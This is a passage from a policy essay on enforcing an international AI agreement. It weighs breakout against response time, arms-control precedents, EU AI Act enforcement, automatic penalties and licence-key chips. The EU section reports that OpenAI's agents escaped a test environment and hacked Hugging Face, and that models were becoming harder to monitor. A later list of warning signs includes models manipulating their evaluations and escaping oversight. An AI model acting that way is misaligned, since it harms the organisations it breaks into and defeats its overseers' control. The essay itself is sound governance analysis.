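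Concentration also means the target has fewer governments to intimidate. In the invented example of an EU vote on coercion, a target with 27 units of retaliation had to divide them among at least four large states to block a finding. To break a chip embargo, it could direct all 27 at the most exposed supplier. Each supplier would then need to gain more than 27 plus its lost sales to keep to the embargo. China could apply this pressure with rare earths, and the United States could do so with military protection. An embargo is therefore easier to organise than a European countermeasure, but easier to break if the target has chokepoints of its own.

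The chips that a target has already installed would keep working in any case, and it may need them only for a few weeks.

### Penalties that only might come

Some states might comply with an AI agreement even if they expected many breaches to go unpunished. If a state would lose 100 from an embargo and gain 20 from cheating, it should comply as long as it thinks cheating is more than 20% likely to bring an embargo. Penalties under an AI agreement could be severe enough to deter cheating even when they are unlikely. Countermeasures under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument must not exceed the injury to the EU, but nothing requires an AI agreement to set such a limit.

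The calculation assumes a loss of 100, but penalties that start late or end early may impose a much smaller one. If the loss falls below 20, even an embargo that is sure to happen will not deter a violator. Iklé doubted that governments would keep sanctions going. He expected an injured state to avoid jeopardising "long-term policies which seem more promising and important" than answering a past breach. A US government about to conclude a trade deal with China might reason the same way about a training run that had already finished. Iklé also expected sanctions to influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones.

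A government that expects its rivals to get away with cheating also has a reason to hide some chips from inspectors, and its rivals have the same reason. The expectation that penalties will go unused could therefore cause the breaches they were meant to prevent.

### Breakout time and response time

A coalition that is willing to act can still be too slow. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to gain what the rule forbids, and response time is how long the other parties need to apply effective pressure. The negotiators of the Iran deal wanted Iran to need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, which left time for the 30-day "snapback" process that would restore UN sanctions.

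For AI, the time needed to reach a banned amount of training depends on the number of chips. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, would need 10^9 seconds, or nearly 32 years, to reach 10^24 operations, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. A thousand such chips, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data, but at 40% of full speed the run would still take 29 days, one day less than snapback.

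The table shows how much computation a violator could complete at full speed before a penalty started. The last two rows use the Anti-Coercion Instrument's normal time limits for talks alone and for the whole procedure.

| Time until the penalty starts | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 30 days (snapback) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
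| 6 months | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 15 months | 3.9 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^27 |

For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the model it released in 2023.

A single training run slightly above the cap would not produce a superintelligence and would give a violator little, since companies have already trained models with more than a hundred times as much computation as the cap allows. The response has to come before the violator gains something dangerous, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much computation that would take. If it took 10^27 operations, 1,000 chips working together would need about 32 years, while 100,000 chips would need less than four months.

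A small hidden project would therefore give the other parties more time to respond than an open breach by a large state. To hide 1,000 chips, a government would have to buy or divert them without the inspectors noticing, which would take time and would itself break the rules. A government that expelled inspectors from a monitored data centre would already have the chips it needed. Some companies run clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and with 100,000 the government could pass 10^24 operations in less than three hours. Trade penalties could hardly affect a run that short, and only sabotage, a military strike or a change of mind by the government would stop it in time.

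Better training methods would shorten these times further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2 in a single step. Another advance of that size would let 1,000 chips do in under two days work that now takes them 12. It might come with little warning, while steady progress would give governments time to adjust the limits.

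Response times in arms control have been much longer. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them into two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the agency's board found it in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty.

In June 1994 the United States proposed UN sanctions, and North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war. That October the two governments reached a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, believed sanctions were instrumental in motivating North Korea's leaders. He presumably meant the threat of sanctions, because the Security Council had not imposed any.

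The deal broke down in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and separated enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen weapons. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council again that February, but China preferred talks. In July 2006, after a round of missile launches, the Council told states to stop missile-related trade with North Korea. It adopted its first broader sanctions on 14 October, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

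Those sanctions came thirteen and a half years after the first finding. That figure overstates the failure, because the 1994 deal froze plutonium production for eight of those years. The delay after the second report to the Council, more than three and a half years, is a fairer measure. North Korea was openly building nuclear weapons, so this case also weakens the idea that high stakes are enough to make governments act.

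Persuading other governments takes up part of any response time. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Many allies were not convinced, and Roberts writes that the episode left them doubting American evidence in later cases. He adds that disputing evidence is more convenient than agreeing to penalties. China's friends could also dispute the evidence if Washington accused Beijing of hiding a training run, and their requests for satellite images alone could take more than 12 days.

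### Enforcing the EU's AI Act

The EU has recently begun to enforce binding rules on developers of advanced models, which gives a first indication of how willing it is to penalise them. Its AI Act applies to any developer whose models reach users in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's guide *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

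National governments don't vote on these measures, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The case therefore meets only two of the pessimist's three conditions. The EU's leading suppliers of these models are American, and Washington regards European technology rules as trade barriers. Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* that the Act burdens American firms disproportionately and could weaken them against China. The think tank ITIF files the paper under "Non-Tariff Attacks".

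American pressure peaked just before the powers took effect. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. In *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), US trade representative Jamieson Greer linked the fine to the 2025 tariff deal. A day later Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU, CBS News reported in *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). He predicted that the penalties would be reversed and promised "a substantial TARIFF", according to the German broadcaster DW.

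The Commission used the mildest of its new powers on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, when it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Sending them to so many companies at once made it harder for Washington to say that the Commission was singling out American firms.

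The Commission then looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic, because agents built on their models had hacked outside organisations. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents, their effects on the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December it did not seem to have fined either company or ordered changes to a model.

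About four months passed between the July break-in and the November questions. In that time, 1,000 chips could have completed ten training runs at the MIRI draft's cap.

Some evidence suggests that American pressure has made the Commission more cautious. Uuk's October newsletter summarises a New York Times report that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not decided whether to toughen regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Chatham House attributes the EU's retreat from AI safety to several causes, including fear of an American backlash, pressure from industry and worries about growth. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, points to American tariff threats and European fears about a smaller US military presence. It also reports that the digital industry spends €151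 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, and that Poland and Denmark favour deregulation for their own reasons.

Other evidence suggests that the EU was not mainly trying to please Washington. The Commission fined Google only days after 25 members of Congress had asked Trump to investigate the EU, according to Euronews' *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (2026). The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The EU would have had more reason to postpone those powers if it had wanted to please Washington, since they fall most heavily on American companies.

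The Commission's restraint also has legal and staffing explanations. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents escaped during such a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law covers that situation. The safety unit of the Commission's AI Office has only about 40 people. Lawfare cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

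Four months is also a short time for a European regulator. The Commission imposed its first fines under the Digital Markets Act, on Apple and Meta, about 13 months after the platforms had to comply. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content on large platforms, took more than two years. Such delays are normal for a law that has to survive appeals, but they would be far too long for a breach that a developer could complete in weeks.

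In November, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU in an open letter to follow its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Evaluations would mainly test whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff. An order against an American developer would better test whether fear of retaliation is holding the Commission back. The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress that month has encouraged Brussels to renew its push for global AI rules, but Trump can threaten tariffs under Section 301 without a vote in Congress.

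## Enforcement clauses written to avoid non-use

The European Commission took about four months to put detailed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, although no government had to vote on them. Governments enforcing an agreement on advanced AI would have to act faster, with less practice at acting together. The agreement's drafters can settle in advance who makes an accusation and what happens if nobody agrees on a response, though they cannot remove those governments' doubts.

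### Findings by inspectors

Governments avoid accusing a powerful state because it retaliates against its accusers. An agreement could have a technical body make the accusation instead. An enforcement clause could require inspectors to report, within 72 hours of asking for access, whether a data centre has exceeded the training limit or refused them entry. Treating refusal as a breach follows anti-dumping practice, where an exporter that withholds its accounts usually gets the highest duty.

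Inspectors can defend a count more easily than a judgement. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), current methods for understanding a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything reliably to another party, and computing power is one of the most promising things to check instead. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, though some would need heavy investment in monitoring equipment. The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), however, would require AI safety institutes to judge whether risks were unacceptable, and a government could dispute such a finding for months. Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) acknowledges that benign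 AI is hard to tell from dangerous AI.

The inspectors also need the power to start a case themselves. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection is very hard to vote down, but a member has to request it, and in the convention's first 25 years no member did.

The drawback is that governments give up control over a body they may not trust, and they will probably fight over its staff instead. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals court until, in December 2019, it had too few judges to hear a case. A government that loses a dispute can now appeal to a court with no judges, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. An AI agreement could guard against this by keeping inspectors in office until their successors arrive and carrying over their budget if members cannot agree on a new one. Some political disputes would remain. In *Safety of AI needs proof,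 not promises*, Dong expects governments to keep arguing over where the red lines lie and where the test data come from.

### Penalties that start by default

Snapback's 30-day wait would be too long for an AI agreement. The agreement could require members to stop exporting AI chips to a state on the day it is found in breach, and to resume only if two-thirds of the other members vote to lift the ban. No single member could then veto the ban, and governments afraid to confront the state could abstain without blocking it. The state would need most members to side with it openly, whereas if the ban required a vote to take effect, enough abstentions could stop it.

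A clause that imposes penalties by default will also impose them when the finding of a violation is mistaken. Governments lose a bargaining chip, since they can't offer to withhold a penalty that has already begun. The default changes only the vote, and states can still ignore the result, as Russia and China did after losing the vote on Iran.

Defaults should therefore work best for penalties that take little effort to apply. A licensing office can enforce a chip ban by not approving applications, whereas an arms embargo needs customs officers willing to search ships. The Iranian case also suggests that the default should cover the monitors, because the sanctions returned automatically in 2025 but the experts who monitored them did not remain in place.

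### Benefits in instalments

A penalty looks less like an attack if it consists of stopping a benefit. Members could receive chips every three months, with each delivery requiring a valid certificate from the inspectors. If a member had no valid certificate, suppliers would withhold the next delivery without having to announce a sanction, and that member would have a weaker excuse to retaliate.

The renewal should not require a unanimous vote, because any member could then delay everyone's chips to get something for itself, much as Slovakia did with the sanctions list.

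Under its 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium production partly in return for instalments of fuel oil, totalling 500,000 tonnes a year. In November 2002, after Washington accused it of secretly enriching uranium, the consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors the next month. Stopping the oil was easy, but it also removed North Korea's main reason to stay in the deal.

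For AI, the larger weakness is that chips already delivered would keep running. Engineers could reduce this problem by building chips that stop working unless they receive a new digital licence key every week.

Few governments would be comfortable with computers that a foreign supplier can switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked or disabled remotely, which Nvidia denied. Jointly run data centres need no hidden switches, because a member that trains its models there can be cut off by closing its account. But members would have to trust the host with their data, and the host would gain leverage over all of them.

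### Steps in place of one large penalty

If a treaty's only penalty is a total embargo, members have a reason to overlook small breaches, because the embargo would hurt them more than the breach. A scale of penalties gives them first steps that hurt them little enough to use.

| What inspectors report | What follows without a vote |
|---|---|
| A late or incomplete declaration | Extra inspections at the member's expense |
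| No access after 72 hours | No new chips or licence keys |
| A finished run above the limit | The same, until the member hands over the model for testing |
| A run that continues after an order to stop | No chips, servicing or cloud access from any member |

Broader sanctions, such as asset freezes, could still go to a vote.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) already separates its steps in this way with its grey and black lists. The Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss anti-corruption organisation, stresses that many countries on the grey list are improving quickly. The FATF can let countries climb the scale slowly, but an AI agreement can't if a banned training run takes four weeks. The penalty should therefore match the size of the breach, so that a large breach brings the heaviest penalty at once. Governments can also see each penalty on a scale in advance, and a rich one may decide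 that some are worth accepting.

### The suppliers, and a fund to protect them

Chip suppliers could apply most of these penalties without the other members. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, exporters would refuse chips to countries without certified regulation. A similar clause could oblige the few governments that license chips, memory and lithography machines to stop issuing licences when the inspectors report a breach, whether or not other members act.

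Few suppliers would be tempted to free ride, but a target could concentrate its retaliation on the weakest of them. A fund could pay a member a fixed share of the exports it loses, say 80%, within two months. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system in 2016, China restricted tourism and put pressure on South Korean companies, and the Hyundai Research Institute estimated the losses for 2017 at about $7.5 billion. Covering 80% of that would take $6 billion. A 1% levy on chip sales would raise this in two years if sales were $300 billion a year, an invented but plausible total.

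A levy on companies would also avoid an annual fight over government contributions to the fund. The international funds for victims of tanker spills already collect their money from companies that receive oil by sea. Article 50 of the UN Charter is a weaker alternative because it lets states hurt by Security Council sanctions consult the Council but doesn't guarantee them any money. In the early 1990s, 21 states consulted the Council under it over the sanctions on Iraq. Like the EU's planned solidarity mechanism, the fund would help more against Chinese retaliation than against American pressure.

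### Joining against complying

States are free to stay out of a treaty, so its penalties must make cheating worse than complying without scaring away states that intend to comply but fear a false accusation.

Suppose membership is worth v to a state and complying costs it k. Cheating in secret would gain it g, which includes the compliance costs it saves. A penalty costs it F. A cheater suffers the penalty with probability d, and an honest member suffers it by mistake with probability e. An honest member then expects v − k − eF and a cheater expects v − k + g − dF. If staying out is worth nothing, the conditions are

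(d − e) × F > g, for complying to beat cheating

e × F < v − k, for joining to beat staying out

Suppose v is 50, k is 20 and g is 45, and cheaters are penalised half the time and honest members 5% of the time. The penalty must then be between 100 and 600. The table starts from these values with a penalty of 200 and changes one value at a time. A negative number means the state cheats or stays out.

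| Change | Advantage of complying over cheating | Advantage of joining over staying out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 20 |
| Penalty rises to 700 | 270 | −5 |
| Inspectors catch 75% of cheaters | 95 | 20 |
| False accusations fall to 1% | 53 | 28 |
| Inspectors accept weaker evidence: 75% of cheaters caught, 20% of honest members accused | 65 | −10 |
| A vote stops three penalties in four | −22.5 | 27.5 |

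Heavier penalties deter cheating but also discourage states from joining. Better detection deters cheating without harming honest members, and it probably attracts them as well, because membership is worth more when the others comply. Fewer false accusations improve both deterrence and membership. But better detection has these benefits only if inspectors get better evidence. If they just lower their standard of proof, they will falsely accuse more states, and honest states will stay away.

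The last row quantifies non-use. States like joining an agreement whose penalties need a vote, and then they cheat. A vote that fails at random has the same effect as a smaller penalty, so a penalty above 400 would restore deterrence. But a penalty can't exceed what the other members are able to withhold, which may be less than 400 for many states. That threshold also assumes votes fail at random, but they fail most often when the state facing the penalty has powerful friends.

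The example assumes one decision, fixed values and a state that cares only about averages. It also assumes that states lose nothing by staying out, but the treaty drafts try to change that. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let only members own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. If a state lost 30 by staying out, the highest penalty it would accept on joining would double from 600 to 1,200. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* similarly suggests making market access conditional on compliance with global safety standards. Either threat works on a country that imports its chips, but much less well on the United States or China.

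A state can also withdraw after it has cheated, so the agreement should provide that withdrawal does not cancel penalties for earlier breaches.

### Warning signs and brakes

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, points out that private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure spread across the world, whereas states built nuclear weapons at identifiable sites. She would begin with shared norms on the gravest risks and turn them into criteria for judging results, because rules about technical processes would be out of date within months. Panels of public and private experts would assess both companies and states. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation,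 while the others would face increasingly serious consequences.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, does not expect the two countries to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military use. She argues that they need only agree on what counts as a catastrophe, since neither gains if AI systems copy themselves, escape oversight or help someone build a biological weapon. She proposes that they agree on the warning signs in advance. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or stop before anyone reached the dangerous capability.

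Her possible signs are:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development practices that leave humans less able to see what the systems are doing

This would let governments make the hard political decision outside a crisis, choosing the signs while nobody stood accused, as they would under GTPO's proposal for the Anti-Coercion Instrument. But only the fourth sign is close to something a meter can record. The others rely largely on what companies observe in-house and choose to report. A company that looks hard for manipulation and reports it honestly would have to pause sooner than one that doesn't look. To offset this, the penalty for concealment would have to be worse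 for a company than the pause.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which Wagman mentions, would probably have counted as the second sign. Washington would then have had to make OpenAI pause while Beijing decided whether to believe it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is the better choice. In the worked example, that means raising both d and F.

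The record of financial-crime rules supports her argument better for smaller countries than for superpowers, since the FATF's members have never agreed to blacklist Russia. Savage (2026), in *Civil Society Donors Should Heed the Risks of FATF Grey List-Induced Panic*, argues that governments too often respond to a listing by suppressing civil society instead of making real reforms. A government facing an AI listing could likewise raid university laboratories and leave its military project alone. Criteria based on results would help only if the panels could see the military project.

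Martin and Kelly (2026), both law professors, reach a similar conclusion in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, where they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

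The first claim depends heavily on the second. If each state most prefers mutual restraint, it needs only reassurance, which audits can provide. If each would rather race while the other holds back, audits have to make secret racing unattractive, and there have to be consequences when they detect it. It is debatable which description fits Washington. Trump's wish to preserve the American lead suggests he would rather race while the other side holds back, though a president who came to fear losing control of AI might prefer mutual restraint.

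### Who would accept such clauses

Great powers are unlikely to accept automatic penalties against themselves. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) describes an accord that lets American AI companies define the scale and scope of their own oversight. A government that asks so little of its own companies is unlikely to let foreign inspectors cut off their chips. Snapback is a poor counterexample, because Russia and China accepted automatic sanctions on Iran, not on themselves. The WTO is a better one, because the United States agreed in the 1990s that other members could retaliate against it almost automatically, but it later disabled the WTO's appeals court.

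NIPP (2026), an American think tank, objects more specifically that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey. The claim about China's intentions is speculative, but the asymmetry is real. Whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits make cheating easier to detect in the United States, so d is probably higher there. Inspectors who count chips and operations would narrow the gap, since they don't rely on Chinese courts. The discovery of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is some evidence that outsiders can catch a closed state cheating, though the radar's size made it easier to find.

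Drafters could apply the automatic clauses only to third countries and let the superpowers restrain each other directly. If inspectors reported that one superpower had refused access, the other's training limit would lapse the same day. Smaller states would object to the double standard, as they do with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a lapse would restart the race the agreement was meant to stop.

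Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that attitudes might change after an accident. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. That convention contains no penalties, so a crisis may lead to a quick agreement that is not enforceable.

False alarms are a bigger problem for automatic clauses than for voted ones. Suppose two of 200 monitored data centres are cheating, and sensors flag 90% of cheaters and 5% of honest operators. The sensors would raise about two correct alarms and ten false ones. If inspectors then visited the flagged sites and cleared nine in ten of the honest operators but none of the cheaters, about one false finding would remain, alongside two correct ones. An alarm should therefore automatically trigger an inspection, and only a failed or refused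 inspection should automatically trigger a penalty.

Cold War negotiators had a similar problem with earthquakes, which could look like underground nuclear tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban differed only on the number of yearly inspections on Soviet soil. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned tests everywhere except underground. Negotiators of an AI agreement could reach the same deadlock over how many alarms inspectors may investigate.

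Automatic steps should also exclude force, because a mistaken embargo can be lifted the next day but a missile strike on a data centre cannot be undone. The draft treaty's dispute procedure is meant to reduce unnecessary strikes and sabotage, and a quick automatic penalty could do the same by giving a worried government a reason to wait.

The supplier clause invites the charge that rich countries are running a cartel. Developing countries made a similar charge against the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began as secret meetings in London in 1975. In 2008, under American pressure, the group exempted India from its main rule even though India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the exemption made the rules look like favouritism. Chip suppliers could weaken the charge by selling at the same price to any state with a certificate, and by letting inspectors from many countries decide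 who gets one. The suspicion would still have some basis, since companies that already own most of the chips also benefit from scarcity. There is also a legal problem, because WTO rules generally forbid export bans, with exceptions for security.

### One suspected training run under two clauses

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that South Korean law uses roughly this figure as a reference point and that a Chinese safety framework has a tier for advanced systems near it. Suppose also that a member state has a data centre with 100,000 imported chips, each running at 40% of its full speed of 10^15 operations a second. A secret run there would reach the limit on day 29, but inspectors become suspicious of its electricity use on day 5.

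The vote-first clause here uses the MIRI draft's deadlines for answering a concern, then allows two weeks for debate and 30 days to put penalties in place. Under the automatic clause, chips need a new key every seven days, and the last key went out on day 7.

| Day | Vote-first clause | Automatic clause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A member raises a concern | Inspectors ask for access |
| 8 | The state has acknowledged the concern | Access refused; deliveries and keys stop |
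| 12 | The state explains that the chips are serving customers | Other members may vote to lift the penalty |
| 14 | Members ask for more evidence | The last key expires and the run stops at about 4.8 × 10^25 |
| 26 | The council votes on a finding | The ban stays unless two-thirds have voted to lift it |
| 29 | The run passes 10^26 | – |
| 56 | The first penalties start, if the finding passed | – |

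The automatic clause stops the run about halfway, but only because of the keys. With ordinary chips, the run would finish on day 29 under either clause. The automatic clause would still start the penalty on day 8 instead of day 56, and the government would know this before the run began.

Now suppose the explanation was true and the state refused access because the customers were its armed forces. Under the vote-first clause it loses nothing, though its neighbours may keep suspecting it and send saboteurs. Under the automatic clause its chips stop on day 14. If inspectors clear it on day 21, the idle week has cost it about $34 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The compensation fund could repay that, but the state could also have avoided the loss by admitting inspectors within the first 72 hours.

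The result also depends on the state's allies. If the state is an American ally and the council needs American consent, the vote-first clause probably fails on day 26 without any public breach. Under the automatic clause, the United States could still protect its ally because American companies would issue most of the keys, but it would have to break the agreement publicly by ordering them to keep issuing keys after the finding.
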